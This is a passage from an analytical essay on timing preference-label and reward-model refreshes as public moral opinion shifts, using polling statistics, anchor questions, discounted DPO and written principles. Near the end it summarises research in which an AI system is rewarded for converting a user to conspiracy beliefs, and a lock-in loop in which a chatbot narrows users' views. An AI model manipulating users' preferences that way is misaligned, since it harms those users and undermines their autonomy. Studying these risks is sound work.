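Quadrupling the number of interviews halves the standard error, and so halves the wait needed between two readings. Gallup would still have to interview about 29,000 people each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point change over one year. Jackman, in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, calculates that a 95% chance of detecting a one-point change takes about 65,000 people per poll.

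Larger samples also don't remove errors that come from a pollster's methods. Jackman compared 66 polls by five organisations before the 2004 Australian election with the result. An online poll and a mostly face-to-face poll had large biases, while three telephone polls had small ones. He calls these biases house effects. Combining polls reduces sampling error, but if their biases run in the same direction, the combined estimate is more precise but still wrong. Pollsters can measure their biases after an election, but they have no vote count to check against on questions such as whether divorce is morally acceptable.

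A constant house effect does not distort a trend, because it cancels out when readings are compared. Changes in question wording, interview method or the kind of people who agree to answer do distort it. Suppose such changes typically shift each reading by one point in either direction. Two readings would then have to be 1.8 years apart for a 50% chance of detecting the trend, and 2.6 years apart for an 80% chance, however many people the pollster interviewed.

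A single permanent change of method can create a false trend. By Weatherhead and colleagues' formula, a jump of d points halfway through n years of readings adds a false slope of 1.5 × d/n. If a new method raises every later reading by three points halfway through a three-year series, the fitted line rises by 1.5 points a year even if nobody has changed their mind. Analysts can allow for a jump of unknown size at a known date, but if the jump falls at the midpoint, which is the worst case, they need more than 50% longer to detect a real trend.

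### Waiting for a swing to fade

A statistically significant difference between two readings means that opinion probably moved, but it may still move back. If a swing loses half its size in each period of length h, its half-life, then after a time g:

share left = 2^(−g/h)

A tenth is left when g is 3.32 times h. The table below applies this to the half-lives already estimated for Black Lives Matter.

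Opinion of the police gives another estimate. *Racing Apart* (Griffin, Quasem and colleagues, 2021) tracked it to early 2021 in the weekly surveys that Reny and Newman had used. Among Democrats, net favourability (the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one) fell from +32 before George Floyd's murder to −12 in mid-June 2020, then recovered to +27 by late January. About 32 weeks after the low, 5 points of the 44-point drop remained, which gives a half-life of about ten weeks.

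| Swing | Half-life | Time until a tenth is left |
|---|---|---|
| Black Lives Matter, balance of opinion | 3 to 7 weeks | 10 to 23 weeks |
| Democrats' net favourability towards the police | 10 weeks | 33 weeks |
| Black Lives Matter, support among all respondents | 20 weeks | 15 months |
| Hypothetical slower swing | 1 year | 3.3 years |

A third reading taken too early can't distinguish a lasting change from a fading swing. Suppose support jumps from 50% to 59%. If the jump is a fading swing, support would be 54.5% after one half-life. That is halfway between the two earlier readings, so a third reading there would fit a swing no better than a lasting change. After 3.32 half-lives, support would be about 51% if the jump was a fading swing and 59% if it was a lasting change.

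A simple rule is to call a change lasting if the third reading is closer to the second than to the first, and a swing otherwise. Gallup's five falls of 2026 ranged from six to nine points, and its margin of error on moral questions is 5 points. At that margin, the rule would be right about four times in five for a six-point fall and nine times in ten for a nine-point fall, provided the swing has had time to fade. It would also mistake a lasting fall for a swing if sampling error had exaggerated the fall.

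Requiring the recovery to be statistically significant would be too strict, because even a complete reversal of a six-point fall would pass that test only about four times in ten.

The observer also has to guess the half-life in advance, and real swings don't follow the formula exactly. In YouGov's polls, approval of Black Lives Matter fell from 57% in June 2020 to 48% in July and stayed at about that level until January 2021. Someone who took a third reading that autumn could reasonably have concluded that the fall was over, but approval was 42% a year after the protests.

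A national average can also return to its old level while the groups within it do not. Net favourability towards the police was +43 both before Floyd's murder and in January 2021, according to Griffin and colleagues. Over that period it fell five points among Democrats and rose five among Republicans, so the gap between the parties grew from 31 points to 41.

A major news event doesn't help predict whether a change in attitudes will last. Vaisey and Kiley, whose method needs at least three interviews with each person to detect lasting change, concluded that such change is rare and seems to happen only around major public events. George Floyd's murder was such an event, but most of the change that followed it faded.

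### How much weight a new reading deserves

Someone who has to act before the third reading arrives can treat the newest result as partly right. Statisticians do this with the local level model, which describes each reading in two steps:

true opinion now = true opinion at the last reading + drift

reading = true opinion now + noise

Drift and noise are both random and average zero, but drift is a lasting change in true opinion, while noise affects only one reading. The ratio q is the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the drift divided by the variance of the noise. If the drift between readings has a standard deviation of 1.02 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.04 points, q is 0.25.

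Each time a reading arrives, the estimate moves part of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

The fraction K is called the gain. After many readings it settles at a constant value, which depends only on q. To find it, measure every variance in units of the noise variance, so that the noise counts as 1. Just after a reading, the estimate has a variance of K. Drift raises this to K + q before the next reading, which has a variance of 1. The best weight for the new reading is the old estimate's share of the combined variance, so K = (K + q)/(K + q + 1). Rearranging gives K² + qK − q = 0, and the positive solution is:

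K = (√(q² + 4q) − q) ÷ 2

With q at 0.25, K is about 0.39. If the old estimate is 60% and a new poll finds 70%, the new estimate is 63.9%.

| Typical drift between readings | q | K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 points | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 1.02 points | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 points | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 3 points | 2.16 | 0.74 |

With a K of 0.39, the latest reading makes up 39% of the estimate, the one before it 24%, and the one before that 15%. The result is as precise as a single poll with about 2.6 times as many interviews. *Tracking opinion over time* (Green, Gerber and De Boef, 1999) recommends this kind of calculation, known as Kalman filtering, for survey research and finds, using polls about party identification, that it can greatly reduce sampling error.

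The calculation also works when some readings are noisier than others, and *Statistical Foundations for a Google Play User-Review Sentiment Index* (2026) gives a version for that case. In the example above, a poll with half the usual number of interviews would get a weight of 0.24 instead of 0.39.

Pooling old and new preference labels also gives the new ones a weight equal to their share of the total, whether or not the developer intends it. In 2022, weekly batches happened to make up 19% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, so they had a weight of roughly 0.19. The formula would give that weight if opinion typically drifted between rounds by about a fifth of the standard error of a round.

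### Swings, trends and reversals in the model

The local level model cannot represent a change that is real but temporary. It treats every movement as either permanent drift or noise that disappears by the next reading. If a yearly poll catches a nine-point swing at its peak and the swing is gone a year later, the estimate with a K of 0.39 is off by 3.5 points in the first year, 2.1 in the second and 1.3 in the third. Using the poll result directly would give a nine-point error in the first year and none afterwards. The errors add up to nine points either way, but the model spreads them over several years.

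One remedy is to treat swings as extra noise. After a year, a swing with a 20-week half-life has shrunk to 16% of its original size, so it is hard to distinguish from sampling error in yearly readings. If swings typically add two points of noise to each reading, q falls from 0.25 to 0.13 and K from 0.39 to 0.30. With a lower K, the estimate moves less in response to swings but takes longer to reflect lasting changes.

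That slowness is already noticeable with a K of 0.39. Gallup's readings on the morality of same-sex relations were 71% in 2022, then 64%, 64%, 64% and 62%. Starting from 71%, the model's estimates for the next four years are 68%, 67%, 66% and 64%, so its 2026 estimate is still two points above that year's poll. The model also lags behind steady trends because it predicts no change between readings. If opinion rises by 1.5 points every year, the estimate stays about 2.3 points too low.

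Adding a slope to the model would remove the lag, but the model would then project the old trend past a turning point, as the trend extended from 2022 did. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) argues for random drift over a straight line in models of election polls, partly because the drift model can recover a straight-line trend when opinion follows one. The local level model, which has no slope, cannot predict a reversal either, because its next movement is as likely to be up as down.

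### Anchor questions and a fixed panel

These calculations all assume that pollsters ask the same kind of people the same question each time. Both the questions and the annotators often change between rounds of preference labelling, so a change of annotators can look like a change in opinion. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift in annotators' labels as a common source of error and recommends calibration tasks and regular audits.

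One such check is an anchor question, a prompt with two fixed answers that annotators judge again in every round. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested anchors on AI judges, which are models that score a chatbot's answers. A falling score can mean that the chatbot has got worse or that the judge has changed. Li had the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labeled items at regular intervals. The chatbot can't affect these items, so the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels can change only if the judge does. When Li replaced the judge with a different model, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter scoring prompt, it was right in 110 of 120.

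Li also found that running an ordinary significance test after every new score, a common way of monitoring, gave a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. A pollster who tests for a trend after every reading and stops at the first significant result makes the same kind of mistake. Li's method works like a series of bets that the judge has changed, starting with a stake of 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks.

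Anchors alone aren't enough for human judgments of moral questions, because the developer wants to measure the annotators' opinions. If the split on an anchor question goes from 70–30 to 60–40, the shift may come from a different group of annotators, since the prompts and answers are the same. A developer can rule this out by asking the same people again.

If the developer has to change vendors, the old and new vendors' annotators can label the anchor questions in the same round. Suppose the old vendor's annotators preferred the accepting answer to an anchor question 70% of the time last year and 69% this year, while the new vendor's annotators prefer it 60% of the time. Opinion has changed by about one point, and the other nine points come from the change of vendor. Weatherhead and colleagues recommend similar overlaps when scientists replace an instrument. In their example, replacing an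 instrument halfway through ten years of data made the estimated trend 1.8 times as uncertain, but only 1.2 times as uncertain with good overlapping measurements.

Asking the same people again also measures change more precisely, since differences between people cancel out. If an anchor question divides 400 annotators evenly and 400 new people answer it in the next round, the standard error of the change is 3.5 points. If the same 400 answer again and one in ten switches sides, it is 1.6 points. Two readings would then need to be 3 years apart, rather than 6.6, to have an 80% chance of detecting a trend of 1.5 points a year.

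The gain is smaller when annotators are less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between chatbot answers, then judged 75 of the pairs again in a later session and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were consistent 74% of the time when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". If 32% of the panel switched sides between rounds, the wait would be 5.3 years. Moral questions could give a different rate, because the pairs in that study tested how chatbots use what they remember about a user.

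Keeping the same annotators doesn't guarantee that they judge in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions change annotators' state during labelling and that this affects the reward model. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows how hard a change in an annotator's judgment is to detect. One annotator, judging whether phrases in research papers were annoying, said yes to 5.6% of the 2026 papers in one batch and 10.0% in another on a different day. Among 80 repeated items hidden in the work, only two of this annotator's labels changed to "annoying" and none changed back, which is too few to tell drift from chance. A rise of 4.4 points would produce only three or four extra changes in 80 items.

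Losing annotators can shift the results too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied people who rated how harmful prompts were on a scale of 0 to 100. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. If inconsistent people are more likely to leave a panel, as seems plausible, the average harm rating will rise even if nobody's opinion has changed. The developer can avoid this by comparing only the ratings of people who took part in both rounds.

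A fixed panel also misses the change that comes from younger generations replacing older ones. On same-sex relations, that change is up to half a point a year, so a five-year-old panel could miss about 2.5 points. Replacing a fifth of the panel each year would limit the error and still leave four-fifths to compare with the year before.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that most widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items or the time records needed for such checks. They suggest adding a small set of repeated items but leave open how small it could be. A panel of 400 people answering ten anchor questions would produce 4,000 labels a round. NVIDIA collected at least 121,000 labels for HelpSteer3-Preference, so one such round would have added about 3%.

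## Refresh schedules and the case for and against each

A developer can measure how far annotators' opinions have moved by repeating anchor questions, but still has to decide when to update the reward model to reflect the change. The developer can update continuously on the latest labels, refresh at long fixed intervals, give older labels less weight, adopt a change only after it has persisted, or settle contested moral questions in written principles.

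### What a refresh changes

If preference labels matched Gallup's polls on same-sex relations, replacing 2022 labels with 2026 labels would narrow the accepting answer's score lead over the disapproving answer from 0.90 to 0.49.

How much the smaller gap changes the chatbot depends on the strength, τ (tau), of the training penalty for departing from the starting chatbot. As Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) set out in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, the best chatbot under that penalty multiplies its original probability of each answer by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the starting chatbot was equally likely to write either of two answers, then:

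share of accepting answers = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/τ))

| Split among annotators | Score gap | Accepting answers, τ = 1 | Accepting answers, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71–29 | +0.90 | 71% | 99.99% |
| 62–38 | +0.49 | 62% | 99.3% |
| 52–48 | +0.08 | 52% | 69% |
| 48–52 | −0.08 | 48% | 31% |

Son and colleagues set τ to 0.1 in their language model experiments. At that setting, few users would notice the nine-point fall from 71% to 62%, but a four-point fall from 52% to 48% would change which answer most users got.

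The timing of a refresh therefore matters most where the public is almost evenly split. In 2026 such issues included abortion, which 49% of Americans called acceptable and 41% wrong, along with doctor-assisted suicide and medical testing on animals. Same-sex marriage was similarly divisive earlier. Gallup found 44% in favour and 53% against in May 2010, 53–45 in May 2011, 48–48 that December and 50–48 in May 2012. A chatbot retrained after each poll with τ at 0.1 would have written the accepting answer 13% of the time, then 84%, then 50%, then 60%. The last two changes in the polls were small enough to be sampling error.

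### A rough test on past polls

Past polls allow a rough comparison of every schedule except written principles. Suppose a developer collected labels each time a pollster asked the question, and the labels matched the poll's result. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the labels in use and the next poll.

The age-weighted schedule gives the newest round 39% of the weight, which matches the gain in the earlier example. The waiting schedule uses the median of the last three readings, so it doesn't follow a jump until a second reading shows it too.

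| Schedule | Gallup, same-sex relations, 2004–2026 | Pew, Black Lives Matter, five polls after June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest reading | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Refresh every five years | 4.9 | 13.2 |
| Weight readings by age | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Wait for a change to persist | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Following the latest poll worked best on same-sex relations because opinion mostly moved in one direction for two decades. Waiting added only 0.3 points of error. Sampling error alone would put even fully current labels one and a half to two points from the next poll, so there was little room for improvement.

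Waiting did much better on Black Lives Matter, but that comparison rests on one event that is known to have faded. A swing that lasted through two readings would have passed the filter. The five-year figure assumes a refresh in June 2020. A developer who instead kept labels from Pew's 2017 poll would have been off by 1.6 points, the same as the developer who waited.

### Following the latest labels

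Continuous refreshing keeps the labels close to current public attitudes, and nobody has to decide which changes should count. But it also picks up all the other influences that shift people's choices from week to week. OpenAI ran into this problem when it used thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o, and participants in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues gave inconsistent answers within days.

Annotators also judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, and collecting judgments more often doesn't solve that problem. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that one-off judgments can mislead when an answer's consequences take time to appear. The woman who asked about her brother's wedding might rate the advice differently a month after the wedding. Asking her again then would improve the label but delay it, whereas a faster schedule collects labels sooner.

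### Long fixed intervals

Labels refreshed every L years are on average L/2 years old. If opinion drifts steadily, a five-year interval gives an average error of 0.85 points for the typical attitude question in Rosenfeld's comparison and 3.75 points for an attitude changing as fast as acceptance of same-sex relations. The error is small for most moral questions, and users get a chatbot whose moral stance seldom changes.

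If a refresh on a five-year schedule happens to fall during a swing in public attitudes, the model keeps that swing for five years, as the 13.2 in the table shows. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a model trained at one moment enshrines temporary norms, and that developers must keep updating it unless they mean it to represent a particular community and time. That is a good argument for refreshing models, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a one-year and a five-year interval.

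### Weighting labels by age

Ordinary preference training counts a label from three years ago as much as one from last week, so a change of opinion in the data looks like noise. Son and colleagues modified direct preference optimisation so that older labels count for less. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation, multiplies each label's loss by:

weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

Here t is the time step at which the annotator gave the label, T is the present step, and γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1. The newest labels have a weight of 1. Most of the language-model experiments use a γ of 0.95, which gives a label 14 steps older about half that weight and one 99 steps older 0.6% of it. If every step contains the same number of labels and the history is long, the newest step supplies 1 − γ of the total weight, or 5%. A γ of 0.61 would match a gain of 0.39.

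Son and colleagues simulated the drift in their experiments. In one, they shifted the preferred answers to survey questions on global issues from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion, at a constant rate over 100 steps. They then tested the chatbot on new questions, scoring it against the final country's answers. The discounted version picked the preferred answer more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. Adding the time step to the prompt barely helped, much as naming a year did little for the chatbots Saha and colleagues tested.

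In another experiment, the labels came from one reward model up to a certain step and from a different one afterwards. When nearly all the labels flipped and the switch came late, discounting did better by up to 20 points. When 70% or fewer flipped, the two methods did about equally well. A fall from 71% to 62% is a net change of nine labels in a hundred, so the gain on real moral opinion might be small.

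Choosing γ is also harder outside a simulation. In the theoretical analysis, the best value depends on an upper limit on how much preferences drift over the whole period, and the developer has to know that limit beforehand. In a third experiment, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the switch, so that labels from before it had roughly 1% of the newest labels' weight or less. A developer in June 2020 would not have known which date to use.

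The method always targets preferences at the latest step, so it treats a temporary swing the same as a lasting change. In every simulation, the new preferences still held at test time. If opinion had jumped and was about to fall back, the formula would have put the most weight on labels from the peak. Giving each new round a low weight limits the error. In the Pew example, this left the labels about five points too high in September 2020, compared with 12 points when following the latest poll. But it also slows the response to lasting changes by the same proportion.

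### Adopting only changes that persist

A developer can collect labels often but refresh the reward model on a topic only when later rounds of anchor questions confirm that a change has lasted. How long to wait depends on how quickly swings in attitudes fade, and the earlier estimates of that time ranged from months to years.

This schedule needs the most discipline. It works only for topics that the anchor questions cover, and the developer has to pay for labels that it may never use. The developer also has to decide what to do while a question is close to 50–50. It could set the score gap to zero as long as the split is within sampling error of even, which with 400 annotators means between about 45–55 and 55–45. Opinion on same-sex marriage stayed inside that range from May 2011 to May 2012, so the chatbot would have favoured neither answer during that year.

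### Writing contested points down

Written principles remove the timing problem for whatever they cover. If a developer writes into its principles that its chatbot should treat a same-sex wedding like any other, neither a swing nor a trend in the polls will change the chatbot's answers until someone edits the document.

The weakness of principles is that they can't cover every case. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) compares a chatbot's training objective to what economists call an incomplete contract, an agreement that can't anticipate every situation. Even in a rule against "harmful bias", the meaning of both words depends on context. The wedding principle would settle the sister's question, but not how to advise a priest whose church forbids such weddings. Someone still has to interpret it, and if an annotator or an AI judge does, the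 interpretation will again reflect opinions from a particular date.

Most developers will therefore end up with a mixture of principles and labels. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, describes the choice as arbitration. Developers must decide how far new preferences should override old ones, and whether high-level safety rules should take priority over both.

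### Why no schedule is neutral

None of these schedules can simply follow what people want and leave the moral choices to them, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual mathematical model of decisions uses one fixed reward function to score every action. Their model lets the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which can change over time and which the AI's own actions can alter.

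The main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. If an AI system shows him one, he rates it −100 but becomes a believer, and he then rates each further one +100. Doing nothing scores 0. If Bob's preferences at each moment count, three conspiracy theories in a row score −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so the best system converts him. If only his original preferences count, the best system leaves him alone. But if Bob had been a believer from the start, the same rule would keep showing him conspiracy theories even after he had changed his mind.

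Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best by the standards of every version of the person. They compared eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. Each rule either rewarded the AI for influence that people might not want or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the best choice.

The refresh schedules correspond roughly to some of these rules. Following the latest labels is close to counting current preferences, and refreshing at long intervals is close to counting the original ones. Written principles resemble a "privileged reward", a single standard the developer believes to be correct. Son and colleagues place their own method in two of the categories, since it favours present preferences and then leaves future users with a chatbot trained on past ones.

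The most cautious rule allows only actions that every version of the person prefers to having no AI. Applied to public opinion, it would allow only answers that both the 2022 public and the 2026 public would prefer to no answer. Practical help with difficult relatives might meet that standard, while an answer on whether the wedding is right might not.

People can also reverse their judgment of which preferences should count when the story changes but the numbers stay the same. If the same figures described someone who hated exercise until a fitness app got them started, the influence would look welcome. The preference data are identical in both cases, so they can't be what makes one change good and the other bad.

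### When a lasting change is a moral loss

Waiting for a change to persist filters out short-lived swings, but a lasting opinion can still be wrong. In Gallup's polls, approval of marriage between Black and white people rose slowly from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021 (Gallup, 2021). In 1978, more than a decade after the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide, 36% approved and 54% disapproved. If annotators' choices had matched that poll, a reward model refreshed at the time would have scored the disapproving answer 0.41 higher than the approving one.

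One response is to train models on the direction of moral change. *ProgressGym* (2024) does this with historical text from 1221 to 2022 and 18 language models that represent different centuries. Its tests include following values as they change and predicting the next change. Prediction is risky, as the fall in American acceptance of same-sex relations after 2022 showed. Even a correct forecast wouldn't settle whether a change was good, because some people will see the recent fall as a loss and others as a correction.

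No schedule can answer this objection, because a schedule is based only on dates and counts. A written principle can keep a reward model from following a bad change in public opinion if the people who wrote the principle are right, but it can just as easily keep the model from following a good one.

### When waiting keeps the old view in force

One argument against infrequent updates is that they favour views that are losing support. Arbel (2025) raises this concern about courts in *The Generative Reasonable Person*. Courts often ask what a reasonable person would think, and might one day consult a language model. Training data record a society's norms at one moment, so models reflect past majorities, a problem Arbel calls "democratic lag". He asks whether judgments about negligence in 2025 should rely on a model trained before the pandemic or the #MeToo movement.

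The lag can matter a great deal when opinion is almost evenly split. Based on Gallup's May polls alone, the waiting schedule would have kept using the 2010 level of support for same-sex marriage until May 2012, a year after the first poll with a majority in favour. With τ at 0.1, the chatbot would have given the accepting answer 13% of the time during that year, compared with 84% if it had used the latest poll. Favouring neither side when opinion is near 50–50 would have removed most of that harm, but it would also have treated an emerging majority as a tie.

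When opinion is far from evenly split, the delay matters little. If attitudes shift 1.5 points a year, labels fall three points behind after two years, which rarely changes the preferred answer. It also helps to do as Arbel suggests and label a model with the date its knowledge ends, retrain regularly and avoid these tools where attitudes are moving fast. A better schedule can shorten the time a reward model lags behind the majority, but not the time the majority lags behind a just view, which for interracial marriage was decades.

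### Groups and countries that move apart

A refresh that follows the national average can hide differences between groups. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who call changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 46% in 2021 to 38% in 2026. Among Republicans it fell from 22% to 5%, among independents from 48% to 42% and among Democrats from 67% to 60%. If annotators' choices matched the party figures, most Democratic annotators would still prefer the accepting answer, but few Republican annotators would. Countries can also move in opposite directions, as Australia and Pakistan did on whether children should learn obedience.

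A schedule can partly answer this objection if the developer tracks groups separately and recruits them in fixed proportions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt) argues for deliberately varied groups of annotators. It argues that individual annotators need not be balanced, because balance can come from combining people with clear and different positions.

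Tracking groups separately takes more time or money. A group that makes up a quarter of each sample has twice the sampling error of the full sample, so two readings must be twice as far apart in time to reveal the same trend. Once the developer knows that two groups disagree, it still has to take the hardest step, which is choosing whether to give everyone the same answer, give each group a different one, or take no side. The refresh schedule doesn't help with that choice.

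### When the chatbot shapes the next labels

All of the schedules treat public opinion as independent of the developer's models. If people pick up opinions from chatbots, later labels will partly reflect the influence of earlier reward models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop. Many users each gather their own noisy evidence about some quantity and also consult one AI, which learns from their beliefs. Each user treats the AI as an independent source, although its view already includes theirs, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly.

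The outcome depends on a threshold:

number of users × AI's trust in each user × users' trust in the AI > 1

The group settles on the truth below the threshold, but above it everyone becomes confident in a false value. A group of 100 users reaches the threshold when each side gives the other's stated belief a tenth of the weight it would give its own. Qiu and colleagues note that people probably trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so having millions of users doesn't automatically put a group over the threshold.

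They also simulated 100 people and one authority with a small language model, using four topics from an online debating forum. In the runs they report, opinion converged to around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulated people instructed to trust an authority may be easier to sway than real people.

The evidence from real users is weaker and mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages, using about 838,000 conversations collected over a year from a site that gave access to ChatGPT models. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a loss after updates, but only two of these results were statistically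 significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version may attract different tasks. A narrower range of subjects also doesn't mean that opinion on any one of them has shifted, which is what would distort preference labels.

If the loop exists, continuous refreshing is most exposed to it, because each round trains the chatbot on what users have just learned from it. Giving new labels a low weight reduces the AI's trust in users, which could bring the product below the threshold. Refreshing less often would slow the loop, but it might only postpone the result, since the threshold doesn't depend on the time between rounds. Never refreshing would break the loop but leave the original opinions in place permanently. Carroll and colleagues add that periodic retraining may not undo the damage, because people whose preferences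 have already shifted will sincerely report the new ones.

No refresh schedule provides the comparison needed to measure the influence. Qiu and colleagues propose randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users but not others. If the two groups later answered the same anchor questions differently, the developer could estimate how much of the change in its labels came from its own product.
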